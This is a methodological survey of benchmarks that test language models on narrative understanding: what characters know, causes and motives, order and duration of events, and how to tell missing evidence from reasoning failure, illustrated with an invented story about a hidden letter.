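In the other character task in *STAGE*, the model plays a character at a given point in the story and answers a question or remark. In scene 55, for example, someone tells Barbara that Violet still insists she owns the house, and Barbara should answer as the person in charge. In scene 75, she should refuse to stay. The main test has 5,425 single exchanges, and another 866 items are longer conversations.

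A judge model scores each reply from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Fidelity covers the character's voice and attitude, and naturalness covers the dialogue. Memory Faithfulness is whether the reply uses the character's past correctly, and Boundary Compliance is whether it avoids anything the character hasn't learned. The judge agreed with human raters on about 86% of a sample of these replies.

The model always receives a description of the character. In some runs it also receives either all the memories the character has at that point or the five that best match the question in a keyword search.

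| Model | Memory score, description only | Memory score, five memories | Memory score, all memories | Boundary score, five memories | Boundary score, all memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.82 | 4.44 | 4.96 | 4.98 | 4.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.80 | 4.37 | 4.88 | 4.95 | 4.88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.76 | 4.19 | 4.69 | 4.89 | 4.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.58 | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.38 | 4.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.53 | 3.24 | 3.62 | 4.21 | 4.08 |

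With only the description, GPT-5.5 still scored 4.76 for fidelity and 4.91 for naturalness. A convincing performance is therefore almost no evidence that the model knows what has happened to the character. Five memories were often not enough, because the search found a relevant one for only 42% of the questions. All eight models tested made the best use of the character's past when they had every memory, but stayed within the character's knowledge slightly better when they had five.

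Even with all the memories, GPT-5.5 scored only 3.72 on memory in the longer conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.19. They scored higher on boundaries, at 4.81 and 4.51. These conversations use different questions from the single exchanges, so the drop in scores between the two can't all be due to length.

### Telling a leak from a lapse of memory

A model can get a character's knowledge wrong by giving the character facts that only the reader knows, or by forgetting something the character has learned. A single accuracy score doesn't distinguish these errors, but the separate scores for memory and boundaries in *STAGE* can. When GPT-5.5 played Ivy, also from *August: Osage County*, it answered a question about her plan to leave for New York with an old line about someone else's sobriety. The reply scored 1 for memory because it ignored her decision to leave, and 5 for boundaries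 because it revealed nothing she didn't know. Gemini 3.1 Pro, playing another character, claimed that an absent mother had died in childbirth, although the reason for her absence was still unknown at that checkpoint. That reply scored 1 for both memory and boundaries.

The boundary score is still a limited test of leaking because the model never receives the later scenes. It can break the boundary only by inventing something or remembering the film. Replacing the names in the scripts raised the boundary scores of four models by 0.01 to 0.06 points. Familiar names may sometimes prompt a model to use what it knows about the film, but the effect is tiny.

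*PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) studied leaking in short stories where the model does receive the facts a character lacks. Models often answered with what was actually true instead of what the character believed. Adding a phrase such as "Liam does not know that" before each event the character had missed substantially raised accuracy on false beliefs without lowering it on true beliefs. The models had evidently failed to take into account who knew what.

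Jeon and Lee then had models write out what the character knows and doesn't know before answering. On false-belief questions about conversations in which a speaker leaves and comes back, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 58.1% with this method and 49.1% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. On a set of short stories, GPT-4o's score rose from 90.2% to 96.5%. Both models are old, and in a novel, a character would miss far more events.

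A tester can tell the two errors apart by giving the model every scene up to the checkpoint, including those the character knows nothing about. In the letter story, suppose the model is given scenes 1 to 19 and asked where Tom thinks the letter is. If it answers "the desk", it has probably leaked scene 9 into Tom's beliefs. If it answers that he has no idea, it has probably lost scene 1. The tester can confirm a leak by removing scene 9 and asking again. If the answer changes to "the piano", the model could find what Tom saw, and the extra knowledge from scene 9 caused the error.

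## Questions about causes and motives

Tom accuses Mara because of what he believes, so a question about his motive is partly about his ledger. The accusation also has a cause he never learns about. If Ines had left the letter alone, the piano would not be empty. Many earlier events could help explain why he accuses Mara, so a test maker needs a rule for deciding which ones belong in the answer.

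### The necessity test

In the 1980s, the reading researchers Trabasso and van den Broek and their colleagues worked out such a rule. As Fletcher and Bloom (1988) explain in *Causal Reasoning in the Comprehension of Simple Narrative Texts*, one event causes another if, in the circumstances the text describes, the second would not have happened without the first. In one of their stories, a farmer who wants a donkey in his barn drops a stone on his cat's tail. The angry cat scratches the dog, the dog barks, and the barking frightens the donkey into the barn. Under this rule, dropping the stone caused the donkey to go in, because in this story the donkey would otherwise have stayed outside, even though dropping a stone on a cat wouldn't normally have that effect.

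Cevasco and van den Broek (2019), in *Contributions of Causality Processing Models to the Study of Discourse Comprehension*, list two further conditions. The cause can't come after the effect, and it must still be in force when the effect occurs, as a goal is while a character pursues it. They also distinguish four kinds of link: a goal motivates an attempt to reach it, an event causes a mental reaction, an event causes a physical change, or an event merely makes another possible. If A is necessary for B and B for C, then A is necessary for C.

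Many researchers add a fourth condition, that the cause was at least partly enough to bring about the effect. *Different kinds of causality in event cognition* (Parra and Radvansky, 2026) uses all four conditions for both short stories and whole novels. For the novels, researchers took the major events from summaries, and two people then scored the links. This makes the work manageable, but a summary might well leave out a detail such as someone moving a letter from a piano to a desk.

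### The chain behind Tom's accusation

| Scene | Event | What it leads to | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tom sees Mara hide the letter in the piano | He expects to find it there, and suspects her when it is gone | Reaction |
| 9 | Ines moves the letter to the desk | The piano is empty | Physical |
| 9 | Tom is away during the move | He has no reason to suspect Ines | Makes possible |
| 14 | Ines wrote the letter five years earlier | There is a letter for Mara to hide | Makes possible |
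| 20 | Tom finds the piano empty | He accuses Mara | Reaction |

Tom would not have accused Mara if any one of these events had not happened. If he hadn't seen Mara hide the letter, he would have had no reason to blame her. If Ines had left the letter alone, he would have found it, and if he had seen Ines move it, he would have known where to look. The events form a network rather than a single chain because two causal paths connect scene 1 to scene 20, one through what Tom saw and the other through what Ines did.

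The row for scene 14 shows why necessity alone isn't enough. If Ines hadn't written the letter, the hiding and the accusation wouldn't have happened, so "because Ines once wrote a letter" passes the necessity test. It fails the fourth condition because writing a letter does little to bring about an accusation five years later. A test maker who marks gold evidence by necessity alone will include many scenes that no sensible answer would mention.

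The table also lists Tom's own reason (scenes 1 and 20) separately from the full cause, which includes scene 9. "Why does Tom accuse Mara?" could refer to either, so the question should make clear which is meant.

### Turning the chain into questions

One way to make a why-question span scenes is to ask for earlier causes. If the question only asks why Tom made his accusation, "Because the piano was empty" is a correct answer, and a model can find it in scene 20. That answer no longer works if the question is "Which two earlier events, one that Tom saw and one that he missed, led him to accuse the wrong person?" The model then needs information from scenes 1 and 9.

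Another approach is to remove an event and ask what changes. The question should name the event. *Eye-Tracking the Production of Counterfactual Alternatives to Narrative Events in Autistic Adults* uses a story in which a child's balloon bursts on a prickly tree, and asks what could have happened differently to prevent this. The question suits a study of how people think up alternatives, but it has too many good answers for a test. *RECON* goes furthest in controlling the answers. A program first builds each case, including which facts depend on which, and the case is then turned into a readable file of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. *RECON* points out that published novels lack this controlled structure.

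A model can also answer a what-if question from a general rule. *Basic Conditional Reasoning* describes children who do this, ignoring what has happened in the story. A test can address this by asking questions for which the rule and the story give different answers. For example, if Mara had left the house for good after hiding the letter, would Tom have found it in the piano? Things usually stay where people hide them, which suggests yes, but nothing in the story suggests that her absence would have stopped Ines from moving it.

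In the third form, the model must choose which of two events in the story caused an outcome. Suppose scene 5 also shows Mara dusting the closed piano. The question is whether her dusting or Ines's visit to the room left the piano empty. Both events happened, so the model can't answer by checking which one is in the text. The dusting leads to nothing, but it is a plausible wrong answer because it involves the obvious suspect and the piano.

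### Blocking the plausible guess

Anyone who knows what an accusation is could guess that Tom accuses Mara because he thinks she took the letter. Most causes in fiction can be guessed this way, since stories would be hard to follow if people acted without ordinary reasons. A test maker can prevent such guesses from working by asking about a link between events that readers wouldn't expect. One example is "Who emptied the piano?", where the natural guess is Mara but the answer is Ines.

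Novels contain many such links. Elkins (2026) argues in *The AI-Fiction Paradox* that a plot needs events that surprise readers when they happen but seem inevitable afterwards. Mystery writers do this deliberately. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) had models write mysteries with a culprit, an innocent character who looks guilty, and enough clues that a careful reader could solve the case but a naive one would get it wrong. A test also needs some ordinary outcomes, because if every answer is unexpected, a model can do well by always choosing the least likely option.

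### Short stories that go against expectation

In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) measured how much models rely on two shortcuts. They had a model write about 2,500 short narratives, each based on a causal chain of events it had invented. Researchers who had not seen the chains reconstructed them correctly from 98 of 100 narratives. The models under test had to say whether one event caused another.

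The first shortcut is to assume that a text mentions causes before effects. Some of the narratives ran backwards, starting with a charity fundraiser, then the wine tasting that made it possible, then the art exhibition that led to the tasting. GPT-4o did very well when causes came first and much worse when effects did, especially with longer chains. Scene 14 of the letter story could mislead a model in the same way, because the book describes the hiding first and then the writing of the letter, which made the hiding possible.

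The second shortcut is general knowledge. In one narrative, a stressful job causes lack of sleep, which unexpectedly makes a woman cheerful. A model that relies on general knowledge will answer that the job did not make her cheerful. Yamin and colleagues also built texts from a large collection of real causal claims. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on these texts, in percent.

| Text | Link and general knowledge | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Model writes out the whole chain |
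|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sentences by a model | Agree | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| New sentences by a model | Conflict | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Sentences from real sources | Agree | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Sentences from real sources | Conflict | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

On the real sentences, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 52.1%, close to chance, when there was a conflict with general knowledge. The problem almost disappeared when the model first wrote out the whole chain and the answer was read from it. But when the model received both its chain and the narrative, the benefit disappeared on the backwards stories. The model evidently had access to the information but still used the shortcut.

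Part of the gain may come from making the model arrange all the events in one chain, since it then can't reply that two events are unrelated. The texts made from real sentences are also hardly stories. One says that fatigue causes accidents in mines and factories, then that accidents are the leading cause of injury among people aged 1 to 34. Those are different accidents, so a reader applying the necessity test could reasonably deny that the first sentence leads to the second. The invented narratives are better evidence, although they are far shorter than a novel and state each link outright.

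### Detective novels without the last chapter

A detective novel scatters its clues over hundreds of pages, so a model that has read only up to the detective's explanation must connect them itself. *DetectiveQA* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,200 four-option questions in Chinese and English. Its novels come from a school of detective fiction that gives readers the same evidence as the detective. The text before the solution averages 118,000 tokens.

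Annotators worked from a model's summary of each novel and its account of the detective's reasoning, then checked the evidence against the text. Each question has reference steps, 8.48 on average, which include clues from the text and the detective's inferences. Models also had to explain their answers, and the reasoning score is the share of reference steps that GPT-4 found in the explanation.

| Model | Correct answers, with text | Correct answers, title and author only | Reasoning score, with text |
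|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.0 | 23.4 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4 | 74.0 | 43.2 | 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.8 | 40.6 | 21.2 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 41.7 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 39.4 | 21.2 |

Most models scored much higher with the text. Llama-3.1-8B scored lower, and Xu and colleagues found that this model recovered almost no clues from texts of more than 100,000 tokens. Without the text, four of the five models scored around 40%, well above the 25% expected from random guessing. Memory of the novels would probably have helped the larger models more, yet GPT-4 was less than three points ahead of Qwen2.5-7B, so many of the correct options may be easy to guess.

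One of the published examples supports this suspicion. It asks why a woman called Sainsbury Seale disappeared, and the options are that she left voluntarily, met an untimely end, eloped or lost her memory. A reader familiar with detective novels would guess the untimely end. The reference reasoning has five steps, but only two cite the text: she left her luggage behind (paragraph 740), and she had arranged to play cards with a friend (paragraph 734). Both clues are therefore within about a page of each other, even though the question has five steps. A high score on DetectiveQA doesn't show that a model connected distant clues unless the tester also reports results for questions whose clues are far apart.

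The low reasoning scores suggest that models often chose the right option without following the detective's argument. The models may also have left out steps that seemed too obvious. There is no human score to show how many of the steps a good reader would write down.

Kshitij Gupta's *WHODUNIT* (2025) sets a simpler task, naming the culprit in public-domain mysteries. GPT-4-Turbo was right in 83.5% of cases and GPT-4o in 82.7%. These scores are not good measures of detection. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), which introduces a small test of its own, notes that the models read the full texts. A full text normally includes the solution, so naming the culprit is close to a sentence-level question. One of the books is *Crime and Punishment*, which shows the reader who commits the murder.

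Gupta also thinks the models had probably seen the novels in training, and replaced the characters' names to check whether they were answering from memory. According to *Watson & Holmes* (2026), another detective benchmark, this lowered GPT-4o's score by only 1 to 3%. As with the renamed screenplays in *STAGE*, such a small drop doesn't rule out memory. In Gupta's test, the model may also have read the answer in the last chapter. *WORTH Benchmark* proposes having models select the sentences that serve as clues, so that a tester can see what an answer is based on.

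*MemGround* (2026) includes a detective game that tests recent models with 27 open-ended questions. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 44.4% correctly, Gemini 3 Pro 33.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2 29.6%. All three scored above 85% on citing evidence, and *MemGround* suggests that models could often find relevant clues but not combine them. With only 27 questions, the margin of error is nearly 20 points either way, so the ranking is unreliable. The scores are probably also lower because the models had no answer options to choose from.

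### Plot holes

A plot hole offers another way to test causes, because the reader notices it only by comparing an event with what earlier events allow. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, made plot holes on purpose, in five automatic steps:

1. A model divides a story into three acts.
2. It lists facts from the first act and keeps those of moderate importance to the plot.
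3. It rewrites the whole story as if one of these facts were false.
4. A program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. A model checks whether the changed lines really contradict the first act.

In the letter story, the fact might be that Tom saw Mara hide the letter. The altered story would keep the original scene 1 but have a new scene 20 in which Tom doesn't know where the letter was hidden. At least three people judged each altered story, and about 70% of them passed. The benchmark, FlawedFictions, combines 207 of these stories with 207 unaltered ones. They average 731 words, and a second set of 200 stories averages 2,703.

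The first score below is the percentage of stories for which the reader correctly said whether there was an error. For the second, the reader also had to identify a sentence that introduces the error and a sentence it contradicts.

| Reader | Short stories, error or not | Short stories, error located | Longer stories, error or not | Longer stories, error located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English students | 76 | 68 | – | – |
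| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 67 | 56 | 35 |
| o1 | 70 | 65 | 61 | 53 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 64 | 58 | 56 | 42 |
| Always "no error" | 50 | 50 | 51 | 51 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the students on the short stories but fell close to chance on the longer ones, which were still only a few pages long. Length may not be the only reason, since the longer stories are all fairy tales from another collection, and the lead author alone checked the altered versions of two thirds of them. Unaltered stories can also contain plot holes. Ahuja and colleagues mention that Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson's war wound two different locations. All the models in the table date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

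Models often mistakenly reported a contradiction when a character was bluffing or only pretending to be kind. They detected the mismatch between the character's words and actions but did not account for the character's reason for it. People rarely made this mistake and more often overlooked a detail.

Ahuja and colleagues also found that models create plot holes when they summarise stories. In one tale, a dragon falls into a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon chases the prince while still asleep. A test maker could deliberately remove a cause in the same way. Without scene 9, nothing in the letter story explains the empty piano, and a model that follows the causes should detect the gap.

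### Whether readers agree about causes

An objection to all these tests is that causes in fiction are matters of interpretation, as Hamilton and colleagues imply by classing causality as perspectival. In *Predicting memory from the network structure of naturalistic events*, people judged which events in films caused which. Their ratings of each event's causal centrality correlated at only .34 on average, compared with .52 for a measure based on similarity of meaning. They also found causal links mostly between neighbouring events, so test makers may find few distant links on which readers agree.

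Even the culprit in a detective story can be debatable. Gupta's answer for Conan Doyle's "Silver Blaze" is John Straker. Holmes reveals that a horse killed Straker in self-defence, and that Straker's own plot led to his death. Both are causes by the necessity test, so a tester who asks "Who is the culprit?" could mean either one.

The usual reply is to ask only about links on which careful readers agree. This is feasible because readers disagree more about some links than others. Cevasco and van den Broek describe a 1989 study in which students gave high ratings to the links between pairs of statements that met all of Trabasso and van den Broek's conditions, and lower ratings when a pair failed one. A test maker can have several readers apply the conditions separately and keep only the links they all accept, which also avoids having to score answers on which readers disagree. Readers are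 unlikely to dispute that the piano is empty because Ines moved the letter. But if Tom and Mara had quarrelled the day before, readers might well disagree about whether the quarrel made him quicker to accuse her, so the test should leave that question out.

The restriction excludes disputed links, which are often the ones that make a novel worth discussing. The most interesting question in the letter story is probably why Ines moved the letter, and readers can't settle it from the text. But a test can still include questions about motives that the story rules out. One such question is "Did Ines take the letter to find out who had written it?" That motive sounds plausible to anyone who has read only scene 9, but scene 14 shows that the answer is no.

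## Questions about the order and duration of events

Scene 14 rules out one motive for Ines. It is also out of chronological order, since it describes the writing of the letter long after the hiding. Questions about time can be about the order in which events happened, the order in which someone learned of them, or how long something took.

| What the question tests | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
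| Story order | Which happened first, the writing or the hiding? | The writing |
| Order in which the reader learns | Which does the reader learn of first? | The hiding |
| Order in which a character learns | Which does Tom learn of first? | The hiding; he never learns of the writing |
| Elapsed time | How old is the letter when the reader learns who wrote it? | Five years |

Hamilton and colleagues put order and duration under time in their classification of narrative tasks. They put suspense, curiosity and surprise, which depend on when the reader learns things, under a separate heading, revelation. They found almost no tests of revelation, and their list of suitable public benchmarks has four for order and none for duration.

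*KnowMe-Bench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a task called Logical Event Ordering, in which models sort events by qualities such as rising danger or emotional intensity. Despite its name, the task does not measure whether models can put events in chronological order.

### Knowing where something is in the text

A model can identify where a passage comes in a book without following the story. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and models could tell which of two 50-word excerpts came earlier in the detective novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. The test included 97 people who had finished the novel within the past month and two Llama 3.1 models that had the whole text in their context windows. Both groups did little better than chance when the excerpts were close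 together and improved as the distance grew. The models were right at least 70% of the time when the excerpts were far apart.

Pink and colleagues then shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, which destroyed the plot. The models did about as well as before, so they could not have been relying on the story. They seem to have used a signal for position in the text, which a single component of each model retrieved.

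That signal is useful for questions about the order in which events are told, but in the letter story, a model relying on it would place the writing of the letter after the hiding and the moving. If a test used only events told in the order they happened, a model could get every question right from position alone. Including flashbacks can show whether a model is doing this. In *NEST* (2026), a benchmark on long videos, five of seven models scored zero on event relations that involve flashbacks.

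### Building an order test

A test maker needs a timeline of the story that also records where the text reports each event. If the letter story takes place over a few weeks, and scene 5 mentions that the piano came into the house three years earlier, the timeline places the piano's arrival before the first scene and records that scene 5 reports it.

| Event, in story order | When it happens | Scene that reports it |
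|---|---|---|
| Ines writes the letter | Five years ago | 14 |
| The piano arrives | Three years ago | 5 |
| Mara hides the letter | Scene 1 | 1 |
| Ines moves it | Scene 9 | 9 |
| Tom accuses Mara | Scene 20 | 20 |

Four of the ten possible pairs of events appear in the book in reverse order, but only one of the four makes a good question. Readers can guess the order in the other three, because nobody can hide or move a letter before it is written, or hide it in a piano that has not yet arrived. The good question asks whether the letter was written before the piano arrived. Either could have come first, so a reader has to combine scenes 5 and 14 to answer. Readers can usually guess the order when one event depends on another, so a test maker should look for reversed pairs with no such link.

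Software can help build the timeline of a long book. Wu and colleagues have a model label each small unit of a narrative as continuing the current scene, beginning a flashback, returning from one or containing only a passing memory. The software then moves the remembered event to its place in the past and leaves whatever prompted the memory where it was. But where a book is vague about time, the software invents exact timestamps. A test maker should not ask how long something took if the answer depends on an invented timestamp.

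Human annotators also need a rule for labelling pairs of events. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026), annotators chose which of two events started first, or marked the pair "simultaneous" or "too hard to tell". A test maker can drop pairs with either of those two labels. Even on short passages, agreement between annotators (kappa) averaged 0.68 across this task and a similar one on causes.

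Each reversed pair needs a matching pair that the book tells in order. For example, a storm in scene 4 and a visit to the dentist in scene 13 are as far apart in the text as the piano and the writing, and neither causes the other. The tester also asks about each pair twice, switching which event the question names first. The table shows how two shortcuts would do on the four resulting questions.

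| Question | Shortcut: the event told first happened first | Shortcut: the event named first happened first |
|---|---|---|
| Which came first, the storm or the dentist? | Right | Right |
| Which came first, the dentist or the storm? | Right | Wrong |
| Which came first, the writing or the piano? | Wrong | Right |
| Which came first, the piano or the writing? | Wrong | Wrong |

Each shortcut gets half the questions right, which is no better than guessing. A tester who has only the first and last kinds of question can't tell the two shortcuts apart.

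### Allen's interval relations

"Before" and "after" are enough for momentary events, but many things in a story last. In 1983, James Allen defined 13 relations that cover every way two stretches of time can be arranged. The table below shows "equal" and six others. The remaining six are the converses of those six, such as "after" for "before". The examples assume that the letter stays in the desk after scene 20 and, except in the row for "during", that moving it takes no time.

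| Relation | Meaning | Example from the letter story |
|---|---|---|
| X before Y | X ends, then Y begins after a gap | The writing, the hiding |
| X meets Y | X ends exactly when Y begins | The letter's time in the piano, its time in the desk |
| X overlaps Y | X begins first and ends partway through Y | Tom's belief that the letter is in the piano, its time in the desk |
| X starts Y | Both begin together and X ends first | The letter's time in the piano, Tom's belief that it is there |
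| X during Y | X begins after Y and ends before it | The moving of the letter, Tom's absence |
| X finishes Y | Both end together and X begins later | The time when Tom's belief is false, the whole time he holds it |
| X equals Y | Both begin and end together | The letter's time in the piano, the time when Tom's belief is true |

*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether models could recover these relations. The researchers wrote 360 short narratives and labelled the relation between every pair of events in each one. The model received a narrative and a list of its events, and had to write out a grid showing how each event related to every other. The median narrative had 241 words and 17 events, which required a grid of 272 entries.

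The answer format caused many of the failures. If a row had one symbol too many, the scoring program discarded the whole row and counted its entries as wrong. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the best of the five models, scored 45.2%, while answering "before" every time would have scored 60.7%. When Sakhawat and colleagues recovered what they could from the broken rows, DeepSeek matched the score for always answering "before". On the pairs it had answered in usable rows, DeepSeek was right 75.3% of the time, while always answering "before" would have been right 59.4% of the time.

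Models almost never identified the overlap relation, which holds between Tom's belief and the letter's time in the desk. They also rarely made errors by combining correct facts wrongly. Of the errors on pairs of events two or more sentences apart, at most 4.4% occurred when the model had correctly labelled two other relations that together gave the answer. Most errors therefore came from misreading the text.

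### How a control hid the effect of reversed telling

About 24% of the before-and-after pairs appeared in the text in reverse order. The table gives the percentage of these pairs that models labelled correctly, counting missing answers as wrong. It leaves out Mistral-Nemo, which gave almost no usable answers.

| Model | Told in story order | Told in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 54.3 | 41.5 |
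| GPT-6 Luna | 43.6 | 28.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 45.0 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 25.7 | 17.5 |

All four models did worse on reversed pairs, but the reversal may not be the reason. Reversed pairs could be further apart in the text or come from longer narratives, where more rows had no usable answer. DeepSeek gave usable answers for about 54% of the reversed pairs and 60% of the others, so missing answers explain part of its lower score on reversed pairs.

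Sakhawat and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to estimate the effect of reversal while holding constant both the correct relation and the distance between the sentences. They found no significant effect for any of the four language models. On its face, this suggests that the reversal was harmless.

The second control made that result almost meaningless. The study scored each pair in the order of the event list, so the correct answer was "after" exactly when the list gave the later event first. Holding the correct answer constant therefore also held the list order constant. Because the list and the text gave the events in the same order for 93.3% of all pairs, this left little variation in telling order to measure.

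Of the four kinds of question illustrated by the storm and piano examples, the study had many of the first and fourth but few of the second and third. The list and the text differed on fewer than 4,000 of the 46,829 before-and-after pairs that DeepSeek answered.

Sakhawat and colleagues then stopped controlling for the correct answer and looked at list order and telling order together. DeepSeek was right on 91% of the pairs when both orders matched the story, about 92% when only one did, and 74% when neither did. GPT-6 Luna's accuracy also fell only when both orders were misleading, to 71%. When the list order was misleading, Gemini got only 38% or 23% right, depending on the text, so it seems to have relied on the list. For DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, two misleading orders together lowered accuracy significantly more than their separate effects would predict. This result was not significant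 for GPT-6 Luna.

This second analysis is more convincing, but it still depends on the few pairs whose order in the list differed from their order in the text. Shuffling each event list before the test would have separated the two orders with very little extra work. Researchers who plan to control for a variable should first check how often it varies independently of what they want to measure.

The study also provides little evidence about novels, since its longest narrative has 1,279 words. The researchers had not yet measured how well annotators agree on the labels, and in 32 of the narratives the labels contradict one another. For instance, event A is labeled as ending exactly when B begins, and B as ending exactly when C begins, but A is also labeled as ending exactly when C begins.

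### How much time passes

Allen's relations don't represent how long events last, and novels often don't state it. *What time is it?* (2020) searched 52,183 novels for explicit mentions of the hour and found them scarce. A reader usually has to estimate duration from what the characters do. *Speak, Memory* reproduces a prompt by Underwood that shows a model how to make such an estimate. In the prompt's example, a detective wakes, makes coffee, showers and dresses, and the estimate is about 75 minutes.

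The prompt also says that the length of a scene doesn't include past events the characters talk about. A test of elapsed time needs a similar rule for flashbacks. The letter story covers a few weeks from scene 1 to scene 20, but five years if the test also counts the writing of the letter.

Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long, Didn't Model*, included elapsed time in a benchmark called TLDM. It uses 40 public-domain novels, ten in each of four length groups from under 32,000 tokens to over 128,000. The model has three tasks:

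- Summarise the plot in one sentence per chapter.
- Give the last known location of every character.
- Estimate how much time has passed in the story.

Each task covers the first quarter, half or three quarters of the chapters, or all of them.

The model under test first does each task on one chapter at a time, with chapters averaging about 3,700 tokens. Software then combines the answers into a reference by joining the chapter summaries, keeping the latest location for each character and adding up the times, so nobody had to read the novels to write reference answers. The same model then does each task on the whole novel, and it scores higher the closer its answer is to the reference.

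This makes it easy to add novels, but the score measures consistency. A model that misunderstands every chapter and the whole novel in the same way scores well. A correct answer can also lose points. Suppose a story skips a year between two chapters that each cover one day. The chapter answers may add up to two days, so a model that notices the gap when it reads the whole book is marked down. In the location task, a character's departure in one chapter can make sense only to someone who has read an earlier one.

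Hamilton and colleagues tested seven models released between February and April 2025: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Scout, Gemma 3 27b, Qwen 3 32b and Mistral Small 3.1. None stayed stable beyond 64,000 tokens, although some had context windows of a million tokens or more. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent, and no model did well on locations. All seven are now old, so the 64,000-token limit shouldn't be applied to the models of late 2026. The limit is also approximate, because 64,000 is the boundary between two of the study's length groups.

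Scores for time estimates held up better than scores for the other two tasks as the novels got longer, but probably not because the models read well. When models received only the title and author, their summary scores fell by about a third and their location scores fell almost to zero, while their time estimates scored about the same as with the text. Shuffling the chapters had no consistent effect on the time estimates either. A model may guess how much time a novel of that kind usually covers, so anyone using TLDM should report the three tasks separately.

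Models also did better on the first part of a novel when they received only that part. Having less text to read may have helped them, or they may have had trouble leaving out later events when given more of the novel.

### Facts that hold only at one stage

"The letter is in the piano" is correct until scene 9, so a question about the letter's location must specify a time. *Respecting Temporal-Causal Consistency* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces ChronoQA, a benchmark that tests retrieval systems on such facts with 497 questions about nine works. One question asks how Hermione Granger would react to a friend's plan to break school rules after the incident with the troll. Early in the first Harry Potter book, she scolds classmates for small offences, but after the troll attack she becomes friends with Harry and Ron and breaks rules with them. A system that retrieves an early description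 of her will give an outdated answer.

Another of their examples concerns when the reader learns something. During Harry's first Quidditch match, someone jinxes his broom, and the text at that point suggests it was Snape. Much later, the reader learns that Quirrell did it and that Snape was trying to stop him. Because the later passage changes what the reader has reason to believe, a question about who the culprit is needs that passage, while a question about whom the reader suspects during the match needs the earlier one.

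ChronoQA names an event in the question. Unlike a checkpoint, this doesn't keep the later scenes from the model. If the model has the whole book and is asked about the moment "just before Ines comes into the room", it has to find that moment and ignore everything after it. A tester can ask the same question about two moments, such as where the letter is after scene 8 and after scene 9, and give credit only if both answers are right. A model that always gives the first or the last location then gets no credit.

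ChronoQA tests understanding of time less than its name suggests. Its largest category is character consistency, with 229 questions, followed by causes, with 96. Others cover symbolism, themes and social context, but no category is specifically for the order of events. (*STAGE* does have a temporal category, which the next section covers.) One published example asks how Watson's narration conveys Holmes's eagerness to explain his reasoning over dinner, which doesn't involve a change over time.

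Models wrote the questions and answers and picked the supporting excerpts. The works include *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* and four Sherlock Holmes books, so a closed-book run is essential. Two of the nine works are Harry Potter novels, which account for 85 of the questions and are still under copyright, although Zhang and colleagues describe all nine as being in the public domain.

Three judge models rated each answer from 1 to 10. The 18 versions of retrieval systems averaged between 3.51 and 7.13. The best was only about half a point ahead of a basic one, which averaged 6.60. The best system keeps a separate record of a character for each part of the story, so that details about Hermione early in the story aren't mixed with later ones. All the systems used GPT-4o-mini, so the scores don't show how a current model would do with the whole book.

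*KnowMe-Bench* provides broader evidence that the way a system stores facts affects how well it answers questions about time. Wu and colleagues gave four models two kinds of external memory for long autobiographical narratives, including Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. Mem0 keeps an updated record of facts, while MemOS keeps a log in chronological order. On questions about how long events lasted and their true order, Mem0 lowered all four models' scores by 1.6 to 3.1 points, while MemOS raised them by 6.7 to 8.4 points.

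Wu and colleagues suggest that a system like Mem0 can record a past fact as a current one. If a narrator recalls liking apples as a child, for example, the system may record that the narrator likes apples now. The experiment didn't isolate this error, and the two systems differ in other ways. A tester could check for it by using a story in which the narrator's tastes have changed, and asking both what the narrator likes now and what the narrator liked as a child.

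## Finding out why a model failed: missing evidence, length or reasoning

A memory system that returns an outdated fact and a model that reasons badly from the right facts can produce the same wrong answer, so a developer can't tell what to fix from a low score on cross-scene questions alone. The evidence may never have reached the model, the model may have overlooked it in a long text, or the model may have had the right scenes and drawn the wrong conclusion. A tester can tell these causes apart by asking the same question several times and changing only the text that comes with it.

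### Five runs of the same question

The gold scenes for "Why does Tom accuse Mara?" are 1, 9 and 20. The table shows what a tester can learn by asking this question in five kinds of run.

| Run | Text the model receives | A right answer suggests | A wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | None | The model remembered or guessed it | The model needs the text |
| Retrieved excerpts | Whatever the retrieval system picks | The excerpts held enough evidence | The excerpts may lack a gold scene |
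| Gold evidence only | Scenes 1, 9 and 20 | The model can combine these scenes | Bad reasoning, or a fault in the question |
| Full-context | The whole story | The model can find the scenes and combine them | Too much text, or bad reasoning |
| Several lengths | The gold scenes and a growing number of others | The model can cope with that length | The added text caused the failure, if shorter versions worked |

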